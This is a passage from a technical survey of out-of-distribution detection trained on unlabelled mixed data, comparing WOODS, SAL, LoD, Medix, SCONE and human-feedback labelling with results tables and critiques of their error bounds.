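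Shah's experiment with apple leaves used larger images and a pre-trained network. The photographs measured 224 by 224 pixels, the classes were healthy leaves and four diseases, and the network was a ResNet-18 already trained on ImageNet. The wild data for WOODS consisted of 1,505 leaf photographs and 1,600 images from ImageNet-O, so $\pi$ was about 0.52. The OOD tests used cars, textures and flowers from three other datasets, which makes this a non-stationary setting. FPR95 and accuracy (averaged over the classes) in percent:

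| Method | Outliers in training | Cars | Textures | Flowers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | None | 100.0 | 94.2 | 100.0 | 93.4 |
| Independent outputs | None | 90.4 | 66.0 | 74.5 | 94.2 |
| WOODS | Mixture | 85.8 | 59.7 | 84.7 | 91.6 |
| Outlier Exposure | Clean | 55.1 | 27.6 | 84.7 | 93.6 |
| Energy-regularised training | Clean | 30.6 | 23.1 | 21.2 | 92.3 |
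| Extra OOD class | Clean | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 94.4 |

"Independent outputs" replaces the softmax with a separate yes-or-no output for each class, so all of them can be low for the same input. It uses no outliers, but it came close to WOODS on cars and textures and beat it on flowers.

The methods below WOODS in the table had labels identifying the outliers, so WOODS had a harder task. Shah also used 400 known outliers to set the margins for energy-regularised training. The experiment therefore doesn't show that Outlier Exposure would beat WOODS on the same mixture. But it shows that 1,600 clean outliers can be more useful than the same outliers mixed with leaf photographs, which supports cleaning a small outlier set by hand where feasible.

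Shah treats the extra OOD class as an upper bound because it had labelled outliers, but Outlier Exposure and energy-regularised training used the same 1,600 images. A more relevant difference may be that the network with the extra class started again from the ImageNet weights, while the other two methods fine-tuned the finished leaf classifier. The extra-class network's near-perfect scores suggest that a pre-trained network can easily tell leaves from other photographs, so the difficulty of the images cannot explain why WOODS missed 85.8% of the cars.

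Limited computing power prevented the study from searching thoroughly for good settings, and WOODS was the method most sensitive to them. The study also reports inconsistent AUROCs for the maximum softmax probability baseline on flowers, 0.415 in the main results and 0.58 in a later analysis. These add up to almost exactly 1, as they would if the score were reversed in one of them, so the gain of WOODS over this baseline is uncertain.

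Shah expects WOODS to improve in practice because deployed systems would collect a larger share of OOD inputs than the half used here, but so large a share seems unlikely for most systems. Katz-Samuels and colleagues consider a low $\pi$ the realistic case because most inputs may remain familiar, and in their experiments WOODS missed more outliers as $\pi$ fell.

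## Filtering likely outliers out of the mixture before training

WOODS trains on the whole mixture, so at $\pi = 0.05$ about 19 of every 20 wild inputs that its loss pushes towards "out" are familiar. The alternative is to filter the mixture first, keeping only the wild inputs that are probably OOD (the candidate outliers), and then train an ordinary two-class detector to tell these candidates from the labelled data. Any filter will let in some familiar inputs and lose some outliers. How well the approach works depends on how many of these errors the filter makes and which inputs they affect.

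### Sorting a mixed set by clusters

In *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*, published a year before WOODS, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2021) trained a network with unlabelled images that included some from the known classes. To find these, they clustered the labelled and unlabelled images together by the network's internal features. If labelled trucks dominated a cluster, for example, they treated the unlabelled images in it as trucks too. They used the remaining unlabelled images as outliers.

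This gives the classifier extra familiar examples as well as cleaner outliers, but its mistakes harm training. If a bus lands in the truck cluster, it is lost as an outlier and also labelled as a truck, so training reinforces the error that a detector should prevent.

### Scoring wild inputs by their gradients

Du, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, proposed a filter based on the gradients of the classifier's loss. The gradient for one input lists how fast the loss on that input changes with each of the network's weights. Their method, SAL ("Separate And Learn"), has six steps:

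1. Train a classifier on the labelled ID data and compute the average gradient $\bar\nabla$ over those data.
2. For each wild input, use the classifier's predicted class as its label, compute the gradient and subtract $\bar\nabla$. Call the result $g_i$.
3. Find the direction $v$, a vector of length 1, that maximises $\sum_i (v \cdot g_i)^2$. This is the top singular vector of the matrix made up of all the $g_i$.
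4. Give each wild input the score $(v \cdot g_i)^2$.
5. Choose a threshold $T$ that, for example, 95% of the labelled inputs fall below. The wild inputs above it are the candidates.
6. Add one output to the trained classifier and train it to separate the labelled inputs from the candidates, while also continuing to train the classification.

For cross-entropy loss, the derivative with respect to the logit of class $k$ is $p_k - 1$ if $k$ is the label and $p_k$ otherwise. The gradient for every weight in the network is a weighted sum of these derivatives. If the predicted class has a probability of 0.99, none exceeds 0.01 in magnitude, and the gradient is usually tiny. At a probability of 0.55, the largest is 0.45. Familiar inputs therefore tend to have smaller gradients than inputs that the classifier labels with low confidence.

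Using the predicted label is essential. When Du and colleagues gave the wild data random labels instead, the average miss rate on CIFAR-100 rose from 1.88% to 57.39%. A photograph that the classifier confidently recognises as an apple has a large gradient if its label is "bus", so with random labels the gradients of familiar inputs no longer stay near zero.

The filter also misses outliers that the classifier labels with near certainty. These outliers produce almost no gradient, so they score as low as familiar inputs. Overconfidence, the problem detectors were originally built to address, therefore limits this filter too.

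Suppose that a network had only two weights, so that each $g_i$ is a point in the plane, and that the wild data consisted of seven pictures. The direction that maximises the sum is $v = (0.8, 0.6)$:

| Wild input | $g_i$ | Length of $g_i$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar photograph A | (0.4, 0.3) | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Familiar photograph B | (−0.4, −0.3) | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Familiar photograph C | (−0.6, 0.8) | 1.0 | 0 |
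| Familiar photograph D | (0.6, −0.8) | 1.0 | 0 |
| House number A | (2.1, 2.2) | 3.0 | 9 |
| House number B | (2.7, 1.4) | 3.0 | 9 |
| X-ray | (−1.8, 2.4) | 3.0 | 0 |

With a threshold of 1, the filter selects both house numbers as candidates and none of the familiar photographs. It misses the X-ray, whose gradient is as long as those of the house numbers but perpendicular to $v$. The house numbers determined $v$ because there are two of them and only one X-ray. The filter can therefore miss a rare kind of outlier when another kind is more common.

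In practice, Du and colleagues compute a separate direction for each predicted class, which accommodates more kinds of outliers. They also tried averaging the score over several leading directions. One direction per class worked best on Textures, where using six raised the miss rate from 5.73% to 7.78%. The result might differ for wild data with many sources of outliers.

In their two-dimensional simulation, the known classes are three round clusters of points, and the wild data contains 9,000 familiar points and 1,000 outliers. Familiar points made up 8.4% of the candidate outliers when the true outliers formed a ring around the clusters, and 6.4% when they formed one distant cluster.

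### What the error bounds require

Du and colleagues prove bounds on both the share of familiar wild inputs that the filter selects as outliers and the share of outliers that it misses.

The bound on familiar inputs is small if some setting of the weights classifies familiar data almost perfectly and there is plenty of data. Under these conditions, the average score of familiar wild inputs is close to zero. Scores are never negative, so if the average is 0.01, at most 1% of the inputs can score above 1. The sampling error in the bound grows with the square root of the ratio of weights to labelled inputs, so it can be large for a network with more weights than training images.

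The bound on lost outliers requires the wild data to differ enough from the ID data. For every classifier with a low enough loss, the average gradient over wild data must differ from the average over ID data by more than some amount $\zeta$. If the optimal classification loss is close to zero, the main error term vanishes once $\zeta$ reaches about $1.011\sqrt{\pi}$.

By the mixture equation, the difference between the two averages is $\pi$ times the difference between the average OOD gradient and the average ID gradient. Dividing the condition by $\pi$ shows how far apart these last two have to be:

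$$\text{gap between OOD and ID gradients} \ge \frac{1.011}{\sqrt{\pi}}$$

That is 1.4 when half of the wild data is OOD, 3.2 at $\pi = 0.1$ and 10.1 at $\pi = 0.01$, so the outliers' gradients have to stand out more when outliers are rarer.

Du and colleagues measured $\zeta$ with CIFAR-100 as ID and Textures as the outliers. At $\pi = 0.5$ it was 2.49, well above the $\sqrt{\pi} \approx 0.71$ that the condition requires. This comparison is weaker than it looks because it depends on the scale of the loss. Multiplying the loss by 10 would multiply every gradient, and hence $\zeta$, by 10 without changing $\sqrt{\pi}$ or which inputs the filter selects. The printed bound seems to lack a division by the highest possible score. With that division, the main term vanishes only if the average outlier has that score, which is hardly realistic. If the average were half the maximum and the threshold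 low, the bound would still allow the filter to lose about half of the outliers.

### How clean the candidates are

The measured error rates are more informative. With CIFAR-100 as ID, Textures as the outliers and $\pi = 0.1$, the filter selected 3.7% of the familiar inputs and lost 30% of the outliers. Out of 10,000 wild inputs, 9,000 are familiar and 1,000 are OOD. The candidates then consist of

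$$0.037 \times 9{,}000 = 333 \text{ familiar inputs} \quad\text{and}\quad 0.70 \times 1{,}000 = 700 \text{ outliers}$$

so about a third of them (32%) are familiar. If the same error rates held at $\pi = 0.01$, there would be 366 familiar candidates and only 70 outliers, and 84% of the candidates would be familiar. Even this would raise the share of outliers from 1% to 16%, which would help people who label the selected inputs by hand.

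Du and colleagues report the filter's errors at several proportions. The familiar share in the following table follows from these rates, and the last column is their miss rate for the finished detector on new Textures images:

| $\pi$ | Familiar inputs selected | Outliers lost | Familiar share of candidates | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3.1% | 37% | 48% | 5.77% |
| 0.1 | 3.7% | 30% | 32% | 5.73% |
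| 0.2 | 4.5% | 22% | 19% | 5.71% |
| 0.5 | 4.7% | 20% | 6% | 5.64% |
| 0.9 | 4.8% | 26% | 0.7% | 5.88% |

The final miss rate barely changes, even though the share of familiar examples among the candidates ranges from almost none to half. It varies more on Places365, from 6.21% at $\pi = 0.05$ to 1.27% at $\pi = 0.5$. None of these tests comes close to the case where most candidates are familiar.

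The error rates may also be too low. Du and colleagues state that SAL trains on only 25,000 labelled images. Yet when they tested the filtering score alone, the classifier's accuracy was 75.96%, exactly the same as that of the network trained on all 50,000. If that network supplied the gradients, it had already learned the labels of the familiar images in the wild data, which would make their gradients unusually small. The paper also gives an error rate for familiar wild inputs at $\pi = 1$, where the wild data contain none, so this figure must come from some other set of familiar images.

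### Separability as a premise about gradients

SAL needs no clean outlier set, and the ID and OOD distributions may overlap. But the filter works only if outliers have larger gradients than ID inputs along the chosen direction. This condition is separability by an especially narrow model class, which consists of thresholds on one score computed from one finished classifier. Du and colleagues call this part of their theory an analysis of "separability".

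The ranking argument behind WOODS does not need this premise and allows any amount of overlap. A filter gives up some of that generality because its errors are not random. Let $s(x)$ be 1 if the filter selects an input like $x$ and 0 otherwise. The density of the candidates relative to the ID data is then proportional to

$$s(x)\,\frac{P_{\text{wild}}(x)}{P_{\text{in}}(x)}$$

Where $s(x) = 0$, this ratio is zero however suspicious $x$ is. A detector that learned the ratio perfectly would therefore accept every kind of outlier that the filter never selects. The filter also selects familiar inputs that are hard to classify, so the detector learns to flag unusual photographs of known classes too.

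If the errors were random, filtering would raise the OOD share of the mixture from 10% to 68%. In the earlier example with Outlier Exposure on a contaminated set, this would widen the confidence gap between the familiar and the suspicious input from 0.22 to 0.64.

Real detectors do better than the perfect learner in this argument. On Textures, the filter lost 30% of the outliers, but the detector trained on the rest missed only 5.73% of new ones, at a false alarm rate of 5%. The network must have generalised from the selected textures to similar ones that the filter would have lost. Such generalisation is reasonable to expect when all the outliers come from one fairly uniform dataset, but it is less likely to help detect the X-ray among the house numbers.

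So SAL again assumes separability, though this is a milder requirement than Outlier Exposure's clean outlier set. No one has to inspect images, and the detector gets worse gradually when the assumption is violated. SAL filters the wild data once. WOODS also depends partly on its initial classifier, but it keeps every wild input in training, so later changes to the network can still reveal an outlier that looked familiar at first. An operator can't verify SAL's assumption either. They can measure the average gradients of the labelled and wild data, but the difference between them doesn't show whether every kind of outlier stands out.

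### SAL against WOODS

In the stationary setting, with CIFAR-100 as ID and $\pi = 0.1$, SAL has an average FPR95 of 1.88%, compared with 7.80% for WOODS-alt, which Du and colleagues call simply WOODS. The following table also shows what each stage of SAL contributes. GradNorm is an older score that uses the overall size of a gradient. FPR95 and accuracy are in percent:

| Method | Places365 | Textures | Mean of five OOD sets | Accuracy |
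|---|---|---|---|---|
| WOODS-alt | 29.58 | 9.12 | 7.80 | 75.22 |
| SAL's score alone, no second stage | 35.94 | 36.38 | 33.58 | 75.96 |
| GradNorm filter, then SAL's second stage | 62.07 | 50.39 | 23.84 | 73.89 |
| SAL | 3.53 | 5.73 | 1.88 | 73.71 |

Most of SAL's advantage in the mean comes from Places365, since both methods miss almost no outliers on the three sets not shown. Neither stage is enough by itself. A poor filter can also be worse than no filter, since the result with the GradNorm filter is worse than the 18.89% of Outlier Exposure on the unfiltered mixture.

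SAL's accuracy is 1.5 points below that of WOODS-alt. A likely reason is that SAL gives the detection loss ten times the weight of the classification loss, while WOODS limits how far the classification loss may rise. With CIFAR-10 as ID, SAL's average miss rate is 0.71% and its accuracy 93.65%, compared with 3.77% and 94.84% for WOODS. Du and colleagues attribute SAL's lower accuracy to training on half of the labels, but WOODS-alt also uses half, so this explains only the difference from the ID-only methods.

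SAL's lead is smaller when later outliers come from a new source. Du and colleagues tested this with CIFAR-10 as ID and web photographs from 300K Random Images as the outliers in the mixture, again at $\pi = 0.1$. Figures are in percent:

| OOD test set | FPR95, WOODS | FPR95, SAL | AUROC, WOODS | AUROC, SAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 5.70 | 4.94 | 98.54 | 97.53 |
| LSUN-Crop | 1.31 | 2.73 | 99.66 | 98.23 |
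| LSUN-Resize | 4.13 | 3.46 | 99.01 | 98.15 |
| Textures | 17.92 | 11.60 | 96.43 | 97.21 |
| Places365 | 19.14 | 14.76 | 95.74 | 96.25 |
| Held-out web photographs | 19.82 | 10.20 | 95.52 | 97.23 |

Over the five new sources, the mean miss rate is 7.5% for SAL and 9.6% for WOODS, but WOODS has the better AUROC on three of them. SAL's clearest gain is on the held-out web photographs, which come from the same source as the outliers used in training.

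For CIFAR-100, Du and colleagues used two versions of Tiny ImageNet, one with cropped and one with resized images. SAL missed 43.11% of the resized images after training with cropped ones in the mixture, and 19.30% of the cropped images after training with resized ones. TSL, an earlier method for unlabelled mixtures, did worse, missing 57.52% and 29.48% respectively. But SAL's miss rates were still far above the 1.88% of the stationary setting, even though only the image preparation had changed.

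SAL still misses fewer outliers than WOODS when the outliers resemble the known classes. When CIFAR-100 supplied the outliers for a CIFAR-10 detector, SAL missed 24.51% of them and WOODS missed 38.92%. When half of the CIFAR-100 classes were OOD, SAL missed 29.71% and WOODS missed 41.28%. Filtering should be hardest in these cases, and SAL does miss many more outliers here than in the standard tests.

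### Letting training losses sort the data

*LoD* objects that labelled data dominate training in the earlier methods, so the network tends to fit outliers to the known classes. It also objects that these methods need a threshold for deciding which wild inputs are OOD, which is hard to choose without known outliers. The second objection applies only partly to SAL, because labelled data are enough to set its threshold at 95%, but not to determine whether 95% gives the best candidates.

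The method in *LoD* gives every wild input the same label, an extra class $K+1$, and trains a classifier on these and the labelled data together. This label is correct for outliers, but for familiar wild inputs it conflicts with the labelled data, which contain similar images with their true classes. Each batch has three labelled inputs for every wild one, so the classifier learns to predict the true classes for familiar wild inputs, and its loss on them stays high. After training, K-means clustering divides the wild inputs into two groups by their average loss over all epochs, and the group with the lower losses becomes the set of candidate outliers. The second stage is the same as in SAL.

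The ideal loss ranks inputs by $P_{\text{wild}}/P_{\text{in}}$, the density ratio that makes learning from a mixture possible. At $\pi = 0.1$, a clearly familiar kind of input turns up 0.9 times with the label $K+1$ for every 3 times with its true label. The ideal probability of $K+1$ is therefore $0.9/3.9 = 23\%$, and the loss is $-\log 0.23 = 1.47$. For an outlier unlike any familiar input, the probability is 1 and the loss is 0. A portrait from the food example, with a ratio of 2.5, would have a probability of $2.5/5.5 = 45\%$ and a loss of 0.79. The filter is in effect a background class trained on the mixture.

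A flexible network could also memorise the label of each wild image, which would bring every loss close to zero. *LoD* relies on networks tending to fit consistent labels before they memorise contradictory ones. Its proof covers a linear classifier and two classes with bell-shaped distributions. In the experiments, detection kept improving as training went from 100 to 500 epochs, so memorisation was not yet a problem.

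K-means sets the threshold automatically, halfway between the two cluster centres. However, it returns two groups even if the wild data contain no outliers, and it has difficulty when outliers are rare. Suppose the losses of familiar inputs follow a bell curve and all outliers have the same lower loss. At $\pi = 0.1$, the outliers have to lie about 3.5 standard deviations below the familiar average before isolating them gives a better clustering than splitting the familiar inputs in half. At $\pi = 0.01$, the distance is about 9. The published tests do not include values of $\pi$ below 0.1.

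On the standard CIFAR-100 benchmark at $\pi = 0.1$, *LoD* reports an average FPR95 of 1.63%, barely below SAL's 1.88%. Its harder tests take the ID and OOD images from different classes of the same dataset. For one of them, the team divided CIFAR-10 into six known and four unknown classes and ran the rival methods from their published code. FPR95 in percent:

| Method | $\pi = 0.1$ | $\pi = 0.5$ | $\pi = 0.9$ |
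|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier Exposure on the mixture | 30.83 | 13.77 | 6.40 |
| Energy-regularised training on the mixture | 38.36 | 9.16 | 2.95 |
| WOODS | 32.33 | 17.89 | 12.82 |
| SAL | 12.95 | 12.76 | 12.95 |
| LoD | 2.56 | 2.32 | 2.19 |

SAL does not improve as the mixture gets cleaner, and at $\pi = 0.9$ both unfiltered methods from before WOODS do better. One would expect this if SAL's filter always misses the same kinds of outliers. *LoD* probably does so much better here because it includes outliers in the training that produces its scores. But on a similar division of Tiny ImageNet at $\pi = 0.1$, it missed 47.61% of outliers and SAL missed 48.35%, so better filtering does not solve every hard case.

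### Replacing the singular vector with a median

*Medix* keeps SAL's gradients and second stage but selects the candidates differently. The filter takes the median of each gradient coordinate over all the wild inputs. It then removes, in one batch, the several thousand inputs whose individual removal would bring these medians closest to the average ID gradient, and repeats until there is little further improvement. The removed inputs are the candidates.

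A median is less sensitive to extreme values than a mean. Suppose that the average ID gradient is 0 in some coordinate and that seven wild inputs have the values −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.2, 3 and 4, where the last two are outliers. The mean is 1.0 and the median is 0.1. Removing the 4 lowers the median to 0.05, but so does removing the 0.2. A single coordinate is therefore not enough to distinguish an outlier from any other value above the median. The method has to rely on outliers deviating consistently across many coordinates.

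The theory in *Medix* concerns an ideal version of the filter that is given the number of familiar wild inputs and keeps exactly that many. Its explicit separability premise is that the average OOD gradient lies at least a certain distance from the average ID gradient. Apart from sampling error, the bound on familiar inputs lost is $\pi/(1-\pi)$, or 11% at $\pi = 0.1$. The proof uses only the number of inputs kept, so a filter that kept the same number at random would satisfy the bound too. The bound on outliers kept by mistake includes the term $(1-\pi)/(2\pi)$, which is 4.5 at $\pi = 0.1$. When $\pi$ is below a third, meaning that more than two thirds of the wild inputs are familiar, this term exceeds 1 and the bound guarantees nothing.

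On CIFAR-100 at $\pi = 0.5$, *Medix* reports an average FPR95 of 5.42%, compared with 6.74% for WOODS. It does not include SAL, but *LoD* reports 1.40% for SAL at the same proportion. The two papers give identical WOODS figures, so the comparison is probably fair, and SAL does better. With ImageNet-1K as ID and Textures as OOD, the median filter missed 7.53% of outliers and WOODS missed 5.43%. Filtering about 15,000 images took between 75 and 91 minutes on a data-centre GPU. *Medix* also chose the filter's settings to maximise detection performance, which requires known outliers.

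The most interesting result in *Medix* comes from a test where the outliers had a different source from those in the mixture. With CIFAR-100 as ID, web photographs in the mixture and house numbers in the test, its detector missed 41.29% of the outliers, while WOODS, Outlier Exposure and energy-regularised training each missed between 68% and 70%. AUROC improved much less, from 86.76% with WOODS to 87.25%, and this was only one test set.

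To isolate the effect of the filter, the team ran an extra experiment in which they selected candidates by low maximum softmax probability and left the second stage unchanged. With CIFAR-100 as ID and house numbers as OOD, the miss rate was 35.43%, compared with 2.86% for Outlier Exposure on the unfiltered mixture. As with GradNorm, training on badly chosen candidates was worse than training on the whole mixture.

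*Medix* also objects that WOODS and SAL assume a fixed ratio of ID to OOD inputs in every batch, whereas real data are mixed at random across the whole collection. This is a reasonable criticism of how WOODS's experiments simulate wild data. It applies less to SAL, which computes its singular vectors from the whole wild set before forming any batches of candidates.

### Weights instead of a cut-off

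The filters described so far make a yes-or-no decision about each wild input. *C-WOE* (Clustering for Wild Outlier Exposure; Lan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps all the inputs and weights them. It uses clustering to give probable outliers a high weight and probable ID inputs a low one, and it updates the weights during training. Lan and colleagues argue that no earlier method makes full use of wild outliers while suppressing the harmful signal from the ID inputs among them. They report better results than earlier methods on real and simulated data, along with theoretical guarantees.

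Updating the weights addresses the main weakness of filtering once, because an outlier that looks familiar at first can gain weight after the network has learned from similar ones. The purity calculation still applies, though. If outliers had an average weight of 0.70 and familiar inputs one of 0.037, familiar inputs would still contribute 32% of the total weight at $\pi = 0.1$ and 84% at $\pi = 0.01$. To keep familiar inputs from outweighing rare outliers, any method has to make the average weight of familiar inputs small compared with $\pi$.

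### Language-model outputs as a mixture

HaloScope, a method from Du's dissertation, extends the same approach from images to text. It treats unlabelled language-model answers as a mixture of truthful and hallucinated ones (answers that state falsehoods as fact). It estimates which group each answer belongs to from a subspace of the model's internal representations, much as SAL uses the leading direction of the gradients, and then trains a truthfulness classifier on those estimates. Du later applied the framework to malicious prompts for models that accept images as well as text. Detecting hallucinations depends more on the separability premise than image classification does, because a hallucinated answer can be on a familiar subject and in the same style as a truthful one. The filter therefore works only if true and false answers have detectably different representations.

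## Shift, drift and manipulation in data collected after deployment

WOODS, SAL and related methods work only if the familiar inputs in the wild data look like the training data. If a driving system is trained in summer, the first snow changes how cars and road signs look. The new data then differs from the old mostly because of snow, and a detector trained on that difference may learn to reject snow.

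### Known classes with a new appearance

Bai, Canal and colleagues (2023), in *Feed Two Birds with One Scone*, add a third part to the mixture:

$$P_{\text{wild}} = (1-\pi_c-\pi_s)\,P_{\text{in}} + \pi_c\,P_{\text{cov}} + \pi_s\,P_{\text{sem}}$$

Samples from $P_{\text{cov}}$ show known classes with a changed appearance (covariate shift), such as cars in snow, while samples from $P_{\text{sem}}$ show unknown classes (semantic shift), such as deer. The classifier should label the cars correctly, and the detector should flag only the deer.

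Let $A_c$ be the share of shifted inputs that the detector accepts and $R_s$ its miss rate on unknown classes. The share of wild inputs that it accepts is then

$$R_{\text{wild}} = \pi_s R_s + \pi_c A_c + (1-\pi_c-\pi_s)(1-R_0)$$

where $R_0$ is the false alarm rate on ordinary familiar inputs. WOODS minimises $R_{\text{wild}}$, which rewards it for lowering $A_c$ as well as $R_s$. Its two constraints offer no protection, because they apply only to the labelled data, which contain no snow.

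Suppose that half of the wild data is shifted and a tenth belongs to unknown classes. Flagging one more percent of the shifted inputs then improves the objective five times as much as catching one more percent of the unknown ones. Three detectors that all flag 5% of ordinary familiar inputs would score as follows:

| Other inputs flagged | Share of wild data accepted |
|---|---|
| All unknown classes, no shifted inputs | 0.88 |
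| All shifted inputs, no unknown classes | 0.48 |
| All of both | 0.38 |

The first detector does exactly what the operator wants but has the worst score on the objective. The second rejects every car in snow and accepts every deer, yet it scores much better than the first.

Bai and colleagues found the same behaviour in practice. They used CIFAR-10 as ID and trained WOODS with wild data in which half of the images were CIFAR-10 photographs with added Gaussian noise, a tenth were house numbers, and the rest were clean CIFAR-10 photographs. The trained detector flagged 58.49% of the wild images. If it accepted 95% of the clean photographs, the ones it rejected and the house numbers account for at most 12 percentage points, so it must have flagged at least about 93% of the noisy photographs.

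Training on this mixture harms the classifier too. Raising an image's energy means lowering its logits, which flattens the prediction and makes mistakes more likely. Results in percent:

| Method | Accuracy, noisy images | Accuracy, clean images | FPR95, house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, energy score | 75.05 | 94.84 | 35.59 |
| Outlier Exposure on the mixture | 37.61 | 94.68 | 0.84 |
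| Energy-regularised training on the mixture | 20.74 | 90.22 | 0.86 |
| WOODS | 52.76 | 94.86 | 2.11 |
| SCONE | 84.69 | 94.65 | 10.86 |

An operator who checked WOODS only on clean images and house numbers would see excellent results and would miss the classifier's 22-point loss of accuracy on noisy images. The loss depends on the mixture. When the unknown images came from Textures instead of house numbers, WOODS classified 83.14% of the noisy images correctly, more than the ordinary classifier did.

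### Keeping a margin around familiar inputs

SCONE, the last method in the table, is the remedy that Bai and colleagues propose. It is WOODS with one constraint changed. WOODS limits the share of labelled inputs whose energy is above zero, while SCONE limits the share whose energy is above a negative margin $\eta$:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\{E_\theta(x_j) \ge \eta\} \le \alpha$$

The wild inputs still count as accepted when their energy is at or below zero. Setting $\eta = 0$ gives WOODS.

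Without a margin, WOODS places its boundary right up against the labelled data, because its training objective favours flagging as many wild inputs as possible without flagging labelled ones. A noisy truck is then flagged too. With $\eta = -10$, most labelled inputs must have energy at least ten units below the boundary. If the network's output changes gradually between similar inputs, lowering the energy of clean trucks also lowers that of the noisy truck. Low energy requires a large logit, and for clean trucks that logit belongs to the correct class, so the noisy truck also tends to be classified correctly.

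The shape of the sigmoid loss probably helps as well. In the experiment with noisy images, the energies of clean test images moved from around −5 to −16. With a slope of $w = 1$, the gradient of the wild loss with respect to energy is about 60,000 times smaller at −16 than at −5, so the loss barely affects familiar and shifted images with very low energy.

A proposition makes the geometric argument exact for two classes. Let $\Delta(x)$ be the difference between the two logits, and set the logits to $\Delta/2$ and $-\Delta/2$. The energy is then

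$$E(x) = -\log\big(e^{\Delta/2} + e^{-\Delta/2}\big) \ge -\log 2 - \tfrac12|\Delta(x)|$$

so an energy below $\eta$ forces $|\Delta(x)|$ above $-2\eta - 2\log 2$. The proposition makes three assumptions:

- Every labelled input has the correct prediction and an energy below $\eta$.
- Every shifted input lies within a distance $\delta$ of a labelled input of the same class, measured in the network's features.
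- $\Delta$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance.

Moving from the labelled input to the shifted one can then reduce the gap between the logits by at most $L\delta$. The classifier is still right about the shifted input, and the detector accepts it, if

$$\eta < -\log 2 - \tfrac12 L\delta$$

With $L = 4$ and $\delta = 1$, any margin below −2.69 is enough. At $\eta = -10$, the gap is at least 18.6 for labelled inputs and 14.6 for shifted ones.

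The argument depends on $L$ staying the same as the margin gets stricter. A network could satisfy a stricter margin by multiplying all its logits by ten, but this would also multiply $L$ by ten and correct no mistakes on shifted inputs. Training therefore needs a constraint that prevents this, such as a penalty on large weights.

The proof that the detector accepts a shifted input does not depend on the input's true class, so the detector also wrongly accepts any unknown input within $\delta$ of a labelled one. If a wolf's features are as close to those of a labelled dog as a snowy dog's are, the margin makes the detector accept both the wolf and the snowy dog.

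### What the margin gains and costs

SCONE outperformed WOODS on a simple test with handwritten digits. The ID data were 25,000 images from MNIST, and the wild data contained 30% distorted digits and 40% pictures of clothing. SCONE classified 96.51% of the distorted digits correctly, compared with 88.10% for WOODS, and its FPR95 was 0.017%, compared with 0.194%.

On CIFAR-10, the margin buys accuracy at the price of more missed outliers. The wild data are again half noisy photographs and one tenth house numbers. Figures are in percent:

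| Margin $\eta$ | Accuracy, noisy images | FPR95 | Wild images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (WOODS) | 52.76 | 2.11 | 58.49 |
| −1 | 55.55 | 2.56 | 57.53 |
| −2 | 58.47 | 3.19 | 55.54 |
| −10 | 84.69 | 10.86 | 17.30 |
| −20 | 84.57 | 19.04 | 16.23 |
| −50 | 84.56 | 19.24 | 16.20 |

Margins down to −2 hardly help, and margins below −10 only increase the miss rate. The classifier gains most of its accuracy between −2 and −10, but Bai and colleagues tested no margins in that range, so a better compromise may exist there.

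An operator without labels for shifted or unknown inputs cannot compute the two middle columns. The proposed rule therefore uses the last column, lowering $\eta$ until the share of wild images flagged drops sharply. The drop means that a large group of wild inputs has moved from "out" to "in", but the group could be noisy trucks or an unknown class that looks like trucks. In the experiment, half of the wild data was noisy and only a tenth unknown, so the right interpretation was obvious to anyone who knew the proportions.

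The margin also matters more when the mixture contains more shifted images. With no noisy images in the mixture, WOODS and SCONE both classified about 76.5% of noisy test images correctly. As the noisy share rose to 10%, 20% and 50%, accuracy fell to 73.65%, 65.55% and 52.76% for WOODS but rose to 78.27%, 80.70% and 84.69% for SCONE.

Results for 19 kinds of image corruption show when the margin is worth using. With frosted-glass blur, it raised accuracy from 38.22% to 69.32%. With snow, it raised accuracy from 88.10% to 90.85%, but FPR95 rose from 2.42% to 13.22%. With defocus blur, WOODS already had an accuracy of 94.76% and SCONE added only 0.10 points, but SCONE's FPR95 was 11.19%, compared with 0.88% for WOODS. The margin can therefore weaken detection even when the shift does not harm accuracy.

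On 100 ImageNet classes, with added noise and unknown plants, SCONE raised accuracy on noisy images from 44.46% to 65.34%, but FPR95 rose from 10.50% to 27.13%, which means it missed more than a quarter of the unknown plants. Whether that is acceptable depends on the application.

Changes of style are harder to handle than noise. PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, tests whether a classifier can recognise seven classes in a style new to it. SCONE's average accuracy was 86.4%, barely above the 85.7% from ordinary training, and on sketches it was slightly worse, at 77.3% against 79.1%. Noise leaves most of a photograph intact, but a sketch lacks a photograph's colour and texture, so the assumption that shifted images stay close to labelled ones is much less plausible for sketches.

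### Labelling a small part of the wild data

A person can usually tell at a glance whether a picture shows a car in snow or a deer. *Out-of-Distribution Learning with Human Feedback* (Bai, Du and colleagues, 2024) uses a small number of such judgements in place of the margin. The method scores every wild image with SAL's gradient score, and a person labels the $k$ highest-scoring images with a known class or "none of these". The shifted images join the classifier's training data. The unknown ones serve as outliers for training a separate detector output to distinguish them from the labelled ID data.

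With Textures as the unknown images, and otherwise the same proportions as before, the number of labels had the following effect. All percentages refer to the same test data:

| Method | Labels from people | Accuracy, noisy images | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WOODS | 0 | 83.14 | 39.10 |
| SCONE | 0 | 85.56 | 37.15 |
| Human feedback | 100 | 86.62 | 22.16 |
| Human feedback | 500 | 89.96 | 7.50 |
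| Human feedback | 1,000 | 90.31 | 4.91 |
| Human feedback | 2,000 | 91.09 | 3.60 |

If each label takes ten seconds, 1,000 labels take less than three hours. That is little work for cutting the miss rate from 37% to 5%. With 1,000 labels, the miss rate on house numbers was 0.12%, so the operator no longer has to choose between SCONE's accuracy and WOODS's detection. On Places365, the miss rate was 15.70%, compared with 30.48% for WOODS and 37.56% for SCONE.

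Most of the improvement comes from having labels at all. When Bai and colleagues labelled 1,000 images chosen at random, the miss rate on Textures was 9.45%, already far below SCONE's. Choosing the images by energy gave a slightly higher miss rate of 10.89%.

The choice of which images to label matters more when the budget is small. Among the 100 images with the highest gradient scores, 43 were textures, 57 were noisy photographs and none were clean familiar ones. Another strategy selected the 100 images closest to the threshold between familiar and suspicious, where labels might be expected to be most informative. Only six of these were textures, and the resulting detector missed 41.72% of the outliers, more than SCONE missed without any labels.

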